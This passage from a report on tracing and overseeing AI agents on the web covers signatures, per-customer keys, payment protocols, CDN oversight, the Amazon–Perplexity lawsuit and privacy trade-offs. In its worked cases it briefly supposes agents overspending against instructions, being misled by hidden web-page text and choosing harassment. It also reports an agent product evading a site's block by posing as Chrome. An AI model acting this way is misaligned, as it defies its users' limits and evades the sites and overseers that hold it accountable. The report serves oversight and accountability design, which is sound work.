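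## From the agent to the person or company responsible

Correctly detecting an agent rarely identifies the person behind it, but a shop with a disputed order needs to know who should bear the loss. Tracing the request to that person or company takes several steps, and different parties hold the records for each step.

### The chain from request to responsible party

Suppose a start-up sells a shopping assistant. It builds the assistant with BrowserUse, rents browsers from Browserbase and pays for access to Anthropic's model. A customer then asks the assistant for running shoes. The start-up is the operator and the customer is the user, and a complete account of the purchase would cover every row of this table:

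| Link | Evidence | Who holds it | What breaks the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (BrowserUse) | Fingerprints and behaviour | The site and its CDN | A genuine browser, or an agent that acts like a person |
| Hosting platform (Browserbase) | Signature or IP address | The site and its CDN | A residential proxy without a signature, or an agent that runs at home |
| Operator (the start-up) | Customer account, billing details and session records | The platform | False account details or deleted records |
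| User (the shopper) | Login, delivery address and card; instructions to the agent | The site and card issuer; the operator | A stolen account, or a site that needs no login |
| Model developer (Anthropic) | API account and the requests sent to the model | The developer | A model that the operator runs itself |

One company can fill several roles. OpenAI is the platform, operator and model developer for ChatGPT Agent, so its records may connect a web request to a user. When someone runs OpenClaw at home, no platform has records of the browser session.

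Two parties' records can be joined only if they share a detail, such as an address, a time or a key identifier. The shop's log might show a request from a Browserbase address at 14:03:07. Browserbase can find the customer only if it recorded which session used that address at that second. If two customers were visiting the shop through the same address, Browserbase would also need the path of the requested page.

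The model developer is less useful for tracing an agent to the person or company responsible than the table may suggest. Anthropic would know the start-up as a customer but might know nothing about the shopper. If the operator runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, on its own computer, the developer receives no record of that use.

Even a complete chain does not show who is at fault. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes an agent that exceeds its budget for a trip and one that buys something its user told it not to buy. Assigning liability in these cases requires knowing who took part, what authority each had and what each did. Most of the methods covered so far help establish only who took part. Flanagan also points out that a site can check whether an agent is authorized to do something without learning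 who authorized it.

### One signature for many customers

When a platform signs all its customers' requests with one key, the signature does not show which customer sent a request. Browserbase wrote that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. How far a site can trust that assertion depends on how well Browserbase screens and supervises the agents, which the site cannot check from the signature.

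Suppose such a platform has 5,000 customers and one of them uses it to test stolen passwords. The shop can block the platform, which also shuts out the other 4,999, or admit it and accept the attack. A rate limit on the shared name is little better, because the attacker's requests use up the allowance all the customers share.

The shop could instead send the platform the time and path of each suspicious request and ask it to deal with the customer. Google's reCAPTCHA team wants a standard feedback loop that lets anti-abuse services tell an agent's operator that a particular interaction was bad, and lets the operator report problems in return. The shop would depend on the platform to act against its own paying customer, though a platform that ignored complaints would risk its reputation with every site that uses the service.

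### Registries and per-customer keys

The platform can also give each customer a separate key. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) describes a plan to do this with Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which rents out cloud browsers. Amazon intended to replace its single service key once the protocol had matured. The plan has four steps:

1. Each customer gets its own key pair and key directory.
2. Amazon or another curator lists the addresses of these directories in a registry, which is a plain text file that anyone can host.
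3. Cloudflare imports the registry and fetches the keys.
4. When an agent signs with its customer's key, Cloudflare verifies the signature and can limit or block that customer alone.

Cloudflare also proposed a "signature-agent card", a file that accompanies the keys and gives the operator's name, a contact address, the agent's purpose and its expected request rate. The operator writes the card, so a dishonest operator can make up a name. Cloudflare describes keys as a pseudonymous form of identity. A site can recognise a returning customer and judge it by its record, but the key does not show who the customer is.

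The platform usually knows more, because it has to bill the customer. Having a separate key for each customer therefore helps an investigation even when the card is false. The site can give Amazon the key identifier, and Amazon can look up the customer's account without matching times and addresses.

Per-customer keys distinguish the operators on a shared platform, but not the users of each operator. If an AgentCore customer is a company with 10,000 users, all of them share its key. Cloudflare says the method does not identify individual users.

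### Hashed user IDs and Trusted Agent Delegation

Cloudflare's hashed user ID can link an agent to a user through the account that the agent logs in to. Cloudflare introduced it to combat account fraud by people and bots. The CDN applies a cryptographic hash to the username from a login, producing a code that stays the same for that account on one domain but differs between domains. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* explains that customers can use the ID in their security rules, and lists it as an early-access feature for enterprise customers of Cloudflare's bot management product.

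In November 2026 Cloudflare connected this tool to personal agents that run on a provider's servers, such as Meta's Muse. AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), a summary of the announcement, explains that login and sign-up records now name any agent that submitted the form, and that a site can list the agents that have acted for each account. If a thief takes over a shopper's account and uses Muse, the shop may notice that the shopper has never used Muse before. It can then block that account's ID without blocking Muse's other users.

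The hashed ID does not exist until someone logs in, so it cannot distinguish between two people using the same agent only to browse. A blocked user can also get a new ID by opening a new account. The shop already has the username, so it learns nothing more about the person from the ID. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* notes that many sites can use a login or purchase history to tell who is behind a request. But a forum that asks only for an email address may know almost nothing about a user, unlike a shop that has delivered to them for years.

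Cloudflare wants operators to supply some of the missing information. Bryan Becker's 2026 Cloudflare post, *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*, announced a coalition for "Trusted Agent Delegation" that will take proposals to standards bodies. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes the post's central rule, the Intermediation Principle, which says that users and sites should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when an agent comes between them. A site should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable an agent's user as well as if that user had visited directly.

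Becker's post also sets out a four-level scale of user identity. A scale makes sense because a news site and a bank do not need to know the same things about a visitor. However, Trusted Agent Delegation is so far a plan for a standard, and Cloudflare has not named the coalition's members.

The principle is also less demanding than it first appears, because a site often cannot hold a direct visitor accountable either if the visitor has no account and connects through a VPN. An agent that fully met Cloudflare's standard could still leave the site with an anonymous user. The post deals mainly with agents on remote servers and treats local agents separately. A local agent has no operator between it and the site that could vouch for its user.

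### Payment networks

A purchase gives the shop another way to reach the user, because a bank or other card issuer knows its cardholder. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe how Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay connect the two by building on Web Bot Auth:

1. The agent registers with Visa or Mastercard, and the network puts its public key in a directory that the network runs.
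2. The agent signs its requests to the shop. It includes a nonce and a tag, either "agent-browser-auth" for looking at products or "agent-payer-auth" for paying.
3. Cloudflare fetches the key from the network's directory, checks the tag, the times and the signature, and rejects any nonce it has recently seen.
4. The payment network links the transaction to a cardholder, and the shop can learn whether the agent represents a returning customer.

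This improves on ordinary Web Bot Auth by requiring the nonce check and by limiting the directory to agents that have registered with the network, so owning a domain name is not enough to be listed.

In Lohe and Allen's example of a browsing request, the signature covers only the shop's domain and the page's path, which would not be enough to protect the contents of an order. A link to a cardholder also doesn't show what the cardholder told the agent to buy.

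The protocols apply only to agents that use them, and an agent can pay by other means. Manic (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* that Cloudflare announced wallets for agents on 4 August 2026 and made identity optional. A site that accepts such a payment may be sure it will be paid without knowing who is paying.

### Proposals for agent identifiers

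Researchers had proposed broader systems before these products existed. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested attaching identifiers to some of an agent's outputs, such as purchases, to link each action to the agent, its user, its developers and the company that deploys it. Only certain parties would be able to see the identifiers.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) describes giving each *instance* of a system its own ID, for example a single chat session with Claude 3. The paper compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 rather than the model. Someone dealing with the instance could use the ID to look up information about it, such as known faults in systems of the same kind. Chan and colleagues consider IDs most worthwhile for agents that can have a large effect, such as those that make financial transactions or contact people.

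An instance ID would be much more useful than a product name for tracing the shoe order. OpenAI could use the ID to look up the session and its user, if it kept the record. But a site cannot build a reputation for an ID that lasts ten minutes. To limit a persistent abuser, the site also needs an identifier that stays the same across sessions, which would make innocent users easier to track.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) develops the idea for responding to incidents. An operating system gives each running program a process ID so that it can limit or stop one program without shutting down the computer. An agent ID could allow the same kind of targeted action. Adoption would be hard, according to the paper. A service that deals only with agents can demand an agent ID, but one that also serves other software would find this harder because ordinary programs do not have agent IDs. Attackers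 could also steal IDs or use them to single out particular agents and their users.

An ID alone does not show what an agent may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a credential that the user issues to the agent. It identifies the agent, gives information about the user, and lists the agent's permissions and their limits. A cryptographic signature protects the credential from changes. A shop could then check that the agent had permission to spend $100 before accepting the order.

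Such credentials are only as meaningful as the user's consent. If an agent asks for permission dozens of times a day, many people will approve without reading, and the credential will record a decision they barely considered. Granting broad permission in advance avoids the interruptions, but then the credential provides little evidence that the user wanted any particular purchase.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) formally defines an identifier as an attribute that every agent in a domain has and whose value differs between any two agents. A "partial identifier" may have the same value for several agents. By this definition, JA4 strings, typing patterns and the name of the underlying model are partial identifiers. The paper favours decentralised identifiers, which are unique and which software can generate cryptographically without a central provider. However, a unique identifier does not make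 anyone responsible for the agent, and one person can generate many of them.

In November 2025 the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged schemes of this kind too new to assess. It said real deployments would have to solve problems of cost, integration with existing systems, and resistance to tampering and circumvention.

### Work in standards bodies

A year later, the standards bodies had many proposals but had agreed on little. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals that are both called AAuth. One, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, extends OAuth, the common standard for giving an app limited access to an account without sharing the password. The other, by Dick Hardt, now contributes to work at the OpenID Foundation. An IETF working group on the identity of software workloads is developing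 a third approach, the AI Identity Management System.

Other documents propose what a delegation should contain. An individual draft by Sharif calls the person, organisation or service that an agent acts for its "principal". The Decentralized Identity Foundation lists seven requirements for delegation. These include that users can pass on only part of their permissions and revoke them later, and that whoever delegates can assign a responsible party each time. Assigning a responsible party matters most when one agent gives part of a task to another, because the site may otherwise see only the last agent in the chain.

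At the IETF's November 2026 meeting, participants in a session called AUDIT discussed whether to start a working group on tracing what agents do and on whose authority. The agenda covered the difference between logging and auditing, three use cases and a possible charter, but excluded presentations of specific solutions. A common format for recording agents' actions and authority is therefore probably years away.

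The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also at an early stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents, in which it asked how organisations could apply existing standards to the agents they use.

### A disputed purchase

Suppose the shopper asks a signed cloud agent for running shoes under $100. The agent logs in to the shopper's account and buys a pair for $180 with the saved card. The shopper sees the charge and tells the card issuer that they did not authorise it.

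The shop can get a long way with its own records. The signature points to the operator's service, the login to an account, and the order to a card and a delivery address. If the shopper has ordered to that address before, hardly any doubt remains about whose account it was. But the same records would exist under four quite different explanations:

| What happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
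| The shopper approved the price and later regretted it | The instructions and any confirmation |
| The agent ignored the limit | The instructions and the agent's log of actions |
| Hidden text on a web page misled the agent | A copy of what the agent read |
| A thief was controlling the agent | The device and address used to log in to the agent service |

The operator is most likely to hold all of this evidence, but it is not a party to a card dispute, which is between the cardholder, the card issuer and the shop. The shopper can probably copy the conversation, but has little reason to hand over a record showing they approved the price. A signature that doesn't cover the request body, like the one Willison published, would not prove that the agent chose the $180 pair.

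US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. This definition clearly covers a thief but poorly fits an agent that the shopper sent to buy shoes, even if the agent overspent, though the definition predates software that makes purchasing decisions.

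Operators may also treat the agent's actions as the user's own. Manic (2026), in *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks*, reports that Muse's web browsing is treated as its user's activity, and that Meta discloses this only in its engineering post.

The shop could sue and ask a court to order the operator to produce its records. If the operator had kept them, they would probably settle what happened, but nobody would sue over $180. A credential stating the $100 limit would be far cheaper than a lawsuit, because the shop could have refused the order. Without one, the shop can trace the order to the right person but can't establish what that person instructed, and it may have to absorb the loss.

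### Harassment from a home connection

In the second case, someone uses an open-weight model to run an agent on a home computer. The agent opens accounts on a forum and posts abuse about a former colleague every few hours. It uses an ordinary copy of Chrome and does not sign its requests.

Most of the chain from the agent to the person responsible is missing, because there is no hosting platform, no company that operates the agent and no API account, and the model's developer has no record of the conversation. The forum may infer from the typing that software wrote the posts, and the writing style may suggest a particular model, but neither shows who is responsible. The forum's useful evidence is the IP address, the times of the posts and whatever the harasser entered at sign-up.

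The address leads to an internet provider, which will normally disclose a customer's name only when legally compelled to. In the United States, the victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena the provider. Police can also seek the records if the posts may be criminal. Providers delete their records after a while, so a lawyer may need to ask the forum and the provider to preserve them before a court has ruled.

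A shared address makes this harder. Suppose the provider puts many customers behind one address and gives each of them 512 of its 64,512 usable port numbers, which keep their connections apart. Then

64,512 ÷ 512 = 126

customers can share the address at once. The provider can pick out the right one if the forum or its CDN recorded the port as well as the address and the exact time. Many servers do not log the visitor's port by default, which could leave the victim with up to 126 households. Posts at several different times would help, since few of those customers may have been using the forum's address on each occasion.

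Even a perfect match identifies only the subscriber, who may share the connection with family, tenants or guests. The best remaining evidence is the agent's configuration, instructions and log, stored on the computer. A court can order someone to produce these files, and police can seize the machine with a warrant, but the owner may already have deleted the files. Responsibility is clear if the instructions were to harass the colleague. If they were to "defend my reputation online" and the agent chose the abuse, the court still has to decide how much of the agent's conduct to attribute to the person who ran it.

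A residential proxy would break the trail much earlier. The forum's records would lead to a household whose connection the proxy service had used, and the subpoena would identify someone who had probably never heard of the victim. To go further, the victim would need the proxy company's records, if it kept any and a court could compel it to hand them over.

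## What intermediaries can do as overseers of agents

An intermediary that cannot trace an agent to a person may still be useful for oversight. It can measure agent activity, enforce a site's rules, slow or stop an agent, warn other sites, and keep records for investigators. Some of these tasks require much more certainty about the visitor than others.

### The case for making agents visible

*Visibility into AI Agents* assesses three ways to oversee agents: identifiers that show which agents are involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Monitoring and logs would help overseers track interactions among several agents, an agent's use of outside tools, and effects that are delayed or spread across many people. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) says visibility also helps in judging whether policies on agents work. It notes that developers can design agents to record their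 own activity automatically, but that agents act too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support identifiers that show which developer is accountable and work with developers to understand how agents behave.

Much of the oversight of agents depends on what the companies that build them choose to record and disclose. If a company says its agent obeys robots.txt, a CDN can check that claim against its own logs, which the company doesn't control.

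Without seeing the user's instructions, though, a CDN can't tell whether an agent that bought the wrong shoes disobeyed its user. It also has trouble noticing delayed effects, because these often appear after the agent has left the site.

### Measuring agent activity

A detector can misclassify many visitors and still support a good estimate of the total, as long as someone knows how often it is wrong. The share of sessions it flags, *p*, includes both the agents it catches and the people it mistakes for agents. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and true agent share *a*,

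*p* = *ra* + *f*(1 − *a*), so *a* = (*p* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*).

Suppose a detector with 90% recall flags 3% of a shop's sessions. If its false positive rate is 1%, agents account for about 2.2% of sessions. If the rate is 2.75%, the highest rate compatible with Wang and colleagues' perfect score, agents account for about 0.3%. The estimate changes almost eightfold depending on the false positive rate, which vendors have not published for visitors known to be human.

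Trends are easier to measure than totals, because constant errors cannot create a trend. But Cloudflare's newest detection engine retrains continuously, so an apparent rise in agent traffic could come from a change in the model. Cloudflare could avoid this by also running a fixed detector only for counting.

Intermediaries can already count agents that declare themselves well enough. Cloudflare lists every bot it tracks in a public directory on Radar, its traffic statistics site. It also offers site owners a dashboard that compares how often each operator crawls their site with how many visitors the operator sends back.

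### Enforcing a site's rules

On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare began letting all its customers set separate rules for three kinds of AI traffic. "Search" covers crawlers that index pages to answer questions later, and "training" covers those that collect material for building models. "Agent" covers software that acts for a person, usually in real time, such as chatbot fetchers and Claude or Gemini operating Chrome. Site owners can block each kind everywhere, block it only on pages with advertisements, or let it in (Cloudflare, *New options to manage AI traffic*, 2026).

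To apply these rules, Cloudflare has to recognise the product and know what it is for. It can recognise a declared visitor from a signature or a published address and look up the visitor's purpose in its bot database, BotBase. An undeclared local agent is much harder to recognise. Cloudflare gives Claude operating Chrome as an example of an agent, yet Claude for Chrome finished its tasks when Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare's earlier controls. The "agent" rule therefore mainly affects agents that identify themselves.

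Some rules govern what a bot does with a page after fetching it, which can't be seen in any request. Site owners can now state in robots.txt whether a bot must store nothing, may quote and link to the page, or may reproduce it in full. Cloudflare denies verified status to bots that reproduce pages in full, and warns that bots abusing the new preferences will lose that status. To detect this abuse, Cloudflare would need evidence from outside its network. For example, Seiden and colleagues planted invented details on websites and later found them in chatbots' answers.

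Crawlers that serve several purposes make this problem worse. In July Cloudflare planned to apply the strictest relevant rule to them from 15 September, so a site that blocked training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot. On 15 September it announced another option in *Have it both ways* (2026). Under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, which includes an "Accountable" designation for crawlers, a site can disallow training and stay in search results. If the same crawler fetches a page for both purposes, the site has to trust the crawler's operator not to train on the page.

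### Slowing or stopping an agent

An intermediary can limit a visitor's request rate without knowing who the visitor is, or even whether it is an agent. It only has to recognise which requests come from the same source. A signing key, an account or a cookie can link requests reliably. An IP address is less reliable because visitors may share addresses or use proxies. When a source sends too many requests, the intermediary replies with the standard web error 429, "Too Many Requests".

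Lee and Elmore describe further tools that Cloudflare planned to release in late 2026. One would put legitimate agents in a queue when a site is busy. A site could also randomly block, challenge or admit each request from a suspected bad bot, so that the bot's developer could not easily work out what triggered a block. Another tool, AI Labyrinth, leads unauthorised bots through endless AI-generated pages, and one setting gives them fake prices or stock levels.

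Showing an agent fake prices requires more certainty than blocking it. A customer whose agent is blocked by mistake may complain, but if the agent reports a false price, the customer may shop elsewhere, and the shop would lose the sale without learning of the error.

Even when a CDN blocks the right agent, it stops only the agent's requests to sites the CDN serves. The agent can continue elsewhere until its user, its operator or a company it depends on stops it. However, the CDN can act within seconds, without waiting for any of them to answer a complaint.

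An error in a central system can also affect many sites at once. Cloudflare's *Bot Management Issues* (2026) describes two faulty detections that the company disabled and then gradually restored from 18 May. The detections had affected some customers since before 1 April, so the fault probably went unnoticed or uncorrected for weeks.

### Warning others and withdrawing trust

A false warning can make an innocent operator lose access to thousands of sites, so issuing one requires stronger evidence than blocking traffic on one site. A valid signature is usually good evidence that the traffic came from the named service, but a fingerprint is not, because many customers may use the same software, as the dispute over Perplexity's crawlers showed.

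Cloudflare's main public sanction is to remove a bot's verified status, which it can do for careless security as well as deliberate abuse. It can remove a service if an attacker takes over the service's addresses, if the service leaves known vulnerabilities unpatched, or if its AI crawler ignores the delay between visits requested in a site's robots.txt.

On 16 October 2026, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced continuing checks on bots that already have Verified status. *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the system was already running inside the company. It tests whether each bot obeys robots.txt and slows down after a 429 error. Cloudflare then places the bot in a "trust band" based on how consistently it has respected sites' preferences, and lists the behaviour behind the rating. Cloudflare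 plans to publish the bands on Radar and later let customers choose the trust level below which they treat a bot differently, but it has not set a date.

CDNs can already make these checks by comparing a site's instructions with the requests that follow. Sorting bots into bands is also fairer than simply keeping or removing them, because a crawler that misses one robots.txt update does not deserve the same treatment as one that ignores every refusal.

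It seems doubtful that the system could have caught Perplexity's behaviour earlier, though Rijo suggests that it could have in principle. The disputed requests used Chrome's name, so a check on the declared crawler's traffic would have found nothing wrong.

The bands may also be hard to interpret for services that many people use. One customer who ignores 429 errors could lower the rating of everyone who shares the service's signature. Cloudflare's proposed header for passing on information about a service's users could distinguish those customers, but only if the service fills it in honestly. A service may also get a low band because it disagrees with the rules. Perplexity, for example, argued that robots.txt should not govern pages fetched at a user's request.

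Cloudflare calls the loss of trusted status across more than 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth". That loss could plausibly deter a large company that signs its requests and needs access to many sites. But the July changes made the status less valuable. Cloudflare used to admit all verified bots by default, but now each site's rule for the bot's category determines whether the bot is admitted. A local agent has even less to lose, because it can pass as its user without trusted status.

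Intermediaries also cannot easily warn each other about agents. The IETF's work on Web Bot Auth excludes the reputation of particular bots, so another CDN can use a standard signature to recognise the same agent but not to learn how it has behaved.

### Keeping records for investigators

An intermediary can keep useful records without identifying anyone at the time. For an unsigned request, the most useful details are the address, port and exact time. Existing systems can log all three, so the larger obstacle is that the intermediary may not have kept them, or may not have kept them long enough.

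For a signed request, the log should include the signed text, the signature and the public key. Investigators could then check the signature months later, even if the operator had removed the key from its directory. Without a stored copy of the key, they might have to rely on the intermediary's word that the signature was valid.

A bot score is much weaker evidence, because a continuously retrained model may give a different score by the time a case reaches court. For anyone to test the original result, the intermediary would need to keep the traits it scored and the model version. Even then, the score would only help show that software made the request.

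### What passes unseen

Cloudflare's 20% is a share of domains, which is a poor measure of how much agent activity the company can observe, because one domain may receive billions of requests and another almost none. Other CDNs cover many of the remaining sites, but they keep separate logs, and many small sites don't use a CDN.

Suppose an agent visits ten sites, each with an independent 20% chance of using a given CDN. The chance that the CDN receives at least one visit is

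1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%,

but the chance that it receives all ten is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. On average it would have records of two. Real agents do not choose sites at random, but the example illustrates why a large CDN may encounter most agents and still be unable to reconstruct what they did.

Much agent activity doesn't involve public websites. An agent may edit files on its user's computer, query a company's internal database, send messages through an app or call an API. Some APIs use CDNs, but a CDN's operator usually can't tell from a valid call whether a language model or an ordinary program chose it.

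Intermediaries are best placed to notice harms that involve repetition across public sites, such as password guessing, bulk copying or the creation of thousands of accounts. They would probably miss an agent that deletes its employer's records over a private network, one that runs a long-running fraud through a messaging app, or several that manipulate a market through brokerage APIs. A CDN can also miss a harmful act on its own network if the act looks normal, as a single purchase with a stolen card does.

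### Other points of oversight

Agent providers, hosting platforms and payment networks can cover some of these gaps:

| Point of oversight | Information available | Power to act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent provider, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT Agent | Instructions, model output and actions across all sites | End the session or close the user's account | Agents that use other companies' models or open-weight ones |
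| Hosting platform, such as Browserbase | Customer account and browser sessions | Shut down a customer's browsers | Agents on home computers |
| Payment network | Card, merchant and amount | Decline a payment | Anything other than a purchase |
| Intermediary | Requests and page behaviour on the sites it serves, whoever made the agent | Refuse access to those sites | Instructions, and activity elsewhere |

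For a well-known cloud agent, the provider is a better first choice of overseer than an intermediary. It can compare the user's instructions with what the agent did and stop the agent everywhere at once. But the provider has a conflict of interest, since it would be reporting on its own product and acting against paying customers. An intermediary's records are therefore useful for checking the provider's account.

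Payment networks have narrower information than either, but stronger evidence of identity. They can also stop the part of a transaction that causes a financial loss. They cannot help with harassment or with data copying that involves no payment.

If an open-weight agent runs on a home computer and buys nothing, the only parties outside the home with any record of what it did may be the internet provider, the website and the website's CDN. Intermediaries matter most in overseeing these agents, which are also the ones they identify least reliably.

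### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

The best-known legal dispute over undeclared agents concerns Perplexity's Comet, whose Assistant can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to adopt a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

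Amazon's complaint, as PPC Land describes it, alleges that Amazon then blocked Comet from customer accounts on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the block. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and identify its agents, as Amazon's Conditions of Use required. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

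On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order about a week later. The Ninth Circuit cancelled it on 4 August.

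The appeals court's reasoning depended on where the agent runs. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. The CFAA applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the court found that the user accessed Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. It therefore concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity.

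McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). In the latest known step in the case, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). No court has yet made a final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law.

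The August ruling gives makers of local agents more protection from hacking claims than makers of cloud agents, which is awkward for oversight because local agents are harder to identify. Cooley notes that a company whose own servers communicate with the website may still face liability under the CFAA, and cloud agents usually work this way.

That protection may have limits. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose customers used its software to buy scarce tickets. RMG also relayed their requests through many IP addresses to avoid blocks. Goldman suggests that courts may look more closely at how much an agent's maker helps its users. If so, a company that supplied residential proxies with its agent might be in a weaker position than one that supplied only the software.

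Sites can still block agents on their own after the ruling. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse assistant after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. According to Constantin, Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, while Meta had said that Muse could not see passwords. The block shows that Amazon could recognise at least some of Muse's visits without Muse identifying itself. Muse began signing some of its requests about three weeks later, but there is no evidence that it did so because of the block.

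### Legal duties to identify agents

No law in the EU or any US state appears to generally require agents to identify themselves to websites. Existing disclosure laws mostly protect people who might not realise they are dealing with a machine. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, if a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This rule could apply to an agent that chats with a shop's staff, but probably not to one that only fills in the shop's order form.

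California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so influence a sale or a vote. It defines a bot as an account that software runs almost entirely, which would probably exclude a shopper's own account that an agent uses occasionally. Utah's law covers businesses that use generative AI to deal with consumers, so it doesn't address a consumer who sends an agent to a business.

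The main duty to identify an agent therefore comes from private rules, such as Amazon's Conditions of Use. The user has usually accepted these rules, but the agent's maker may not have. If a court enforces them only against users, a shopper could be responsible for a disguise that the maker built into the agent without the shopper's knowledge.

The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 offers another model. It prohibits evading the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits, but doesn't require anyone to declare a bot. A similar law for agents could make it illegal to return under a false name after being blocked, which would give sites a legal claim that doesn't depend on a broad reading of hacking laws. Enforcing it would still require evidence of who evaded the block. Legislators would also need to protect people who change their browser's user-agent string or hide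 their IP address for privacy.

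## Privacy, gatekeeping and the accountability of intermediaries

The traits that reveal an agent's browser also distinguish one person's browser from another's. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the students' fingerprints varied so much that a script looking for agents could probably have recognised many of the students on their next visit, even if they had deleted their cookies. Cloudflare acknowledges that sites can use the same information for other purposes, such as personalised advertising. Visitors cannot tell whether a site is using it to detect agents or for something else.

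Browser makers have restricted fingerprinting and hidden IP addresses to limit tracking. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* explains that anti-abuse systems depend on the same signals as trackers, so people who protect their privacy get more CAPTCHAs, login demands and block pages.

### Logins and approved devices

A site that cannot rely on fingerprints can require visitors to log in. Mozilla (2026) points out that an email address or a shared login, such as a Google account, allows the same tracking across sites that browsers have been trying to stop. Cloudflare expects that if enough sites require logins, people will lose access to free articles that don't need an account, and some publishers will leave the open web and sell their content directly to AI companies.

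Sites could instead require device attestation, in which hardware built into a device certifies the software running on it. Google's Web Environment Integrity, which it abandoned in 2023, would have shown sites which browser, operating system and device a visitor was using. Mozilla objects that sites could then have admitted only approved browsers, making it almost impossible to launch a new one. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, reveal much less. An Apple device receives a limited batch of single-use tokens that sites cannot link to one another. But the system still depends on the manufacturer having ultimate control over what the device runs.

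Attestation would also do little against the agents that are hardest to detect. A device running a local agent such as Claude for Chrome could correctly attest that it is an approved device running an approved browser.

Cloudflare proposes judging any new method by whether anyone, anywhere, could build their own device and browser, choose any operating system, and still get access to the web. Compulsory attestation fails this test.

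### Cloudflare's trilemma

Cloudflare describes the underlying difficulty as a trilemma, in which a system that governs access can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three.

| Combination | Cloudflare's example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised and anonymous | The web by default | A blocked visitor can return under a new identity |
| Decentralised and accountable | "Log in with" buttons | Visitors have to register and reveal their activity to a third party |
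| Anonymous and accountable | None in wide use | Someone has to set rules and enforce them |

Cloudflare does not prove that a system cannot have all three, and it ends the same post by setting out to build one that is "privacy-preserving, open, accountable". Apple's tokens are also a partial exception to the last row, since they allow rate limits without revealing who the visitor is. However, Apple controls who can have them.

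"Accountable" can mean that a site can limit a visitor who misbehaves, or that somebody can find out who the visitor is. Anonymous credentials are an attempt to let sites limit misbehaving visitors without anybody finding out who they are.

### How an anonymous token works

The best-known system of this kind is Privacy Pass, originally developed to spare users of Tor from repeated CAPTCHAs on Cloudflare's network. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, divide the work among a client, an attester that checks the client, an issuer that signs tokens, and the website. If the shoe shop used the system to limit a cloud agent, the process could run as follows:

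1. The shop asks the agent for a token and names an issuer it trusts.
2. The agent's platform acts as attester. It checks that the user has logged in and has not used up an allowance of, say, 100 tokens an hour.
3. The agent picks a random number, disguises ("blinds") it, and sends the result to the issuer.
4. The issuer signs the blinded number without learning the original. The agent removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
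5. The agent gives the shop the number and the signature. The shop checks the signature and confirms that nobody has used the number before.

The blinding can use RSA, a common signature method. The issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. To get a signature on *m*, the agent picks a random *r* and sends *m* × *r*^*e*. The issuer raises this to the power *d*, which gives

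(*m* × *r*^*e*)^*d* = *m*^*d* × *r*,

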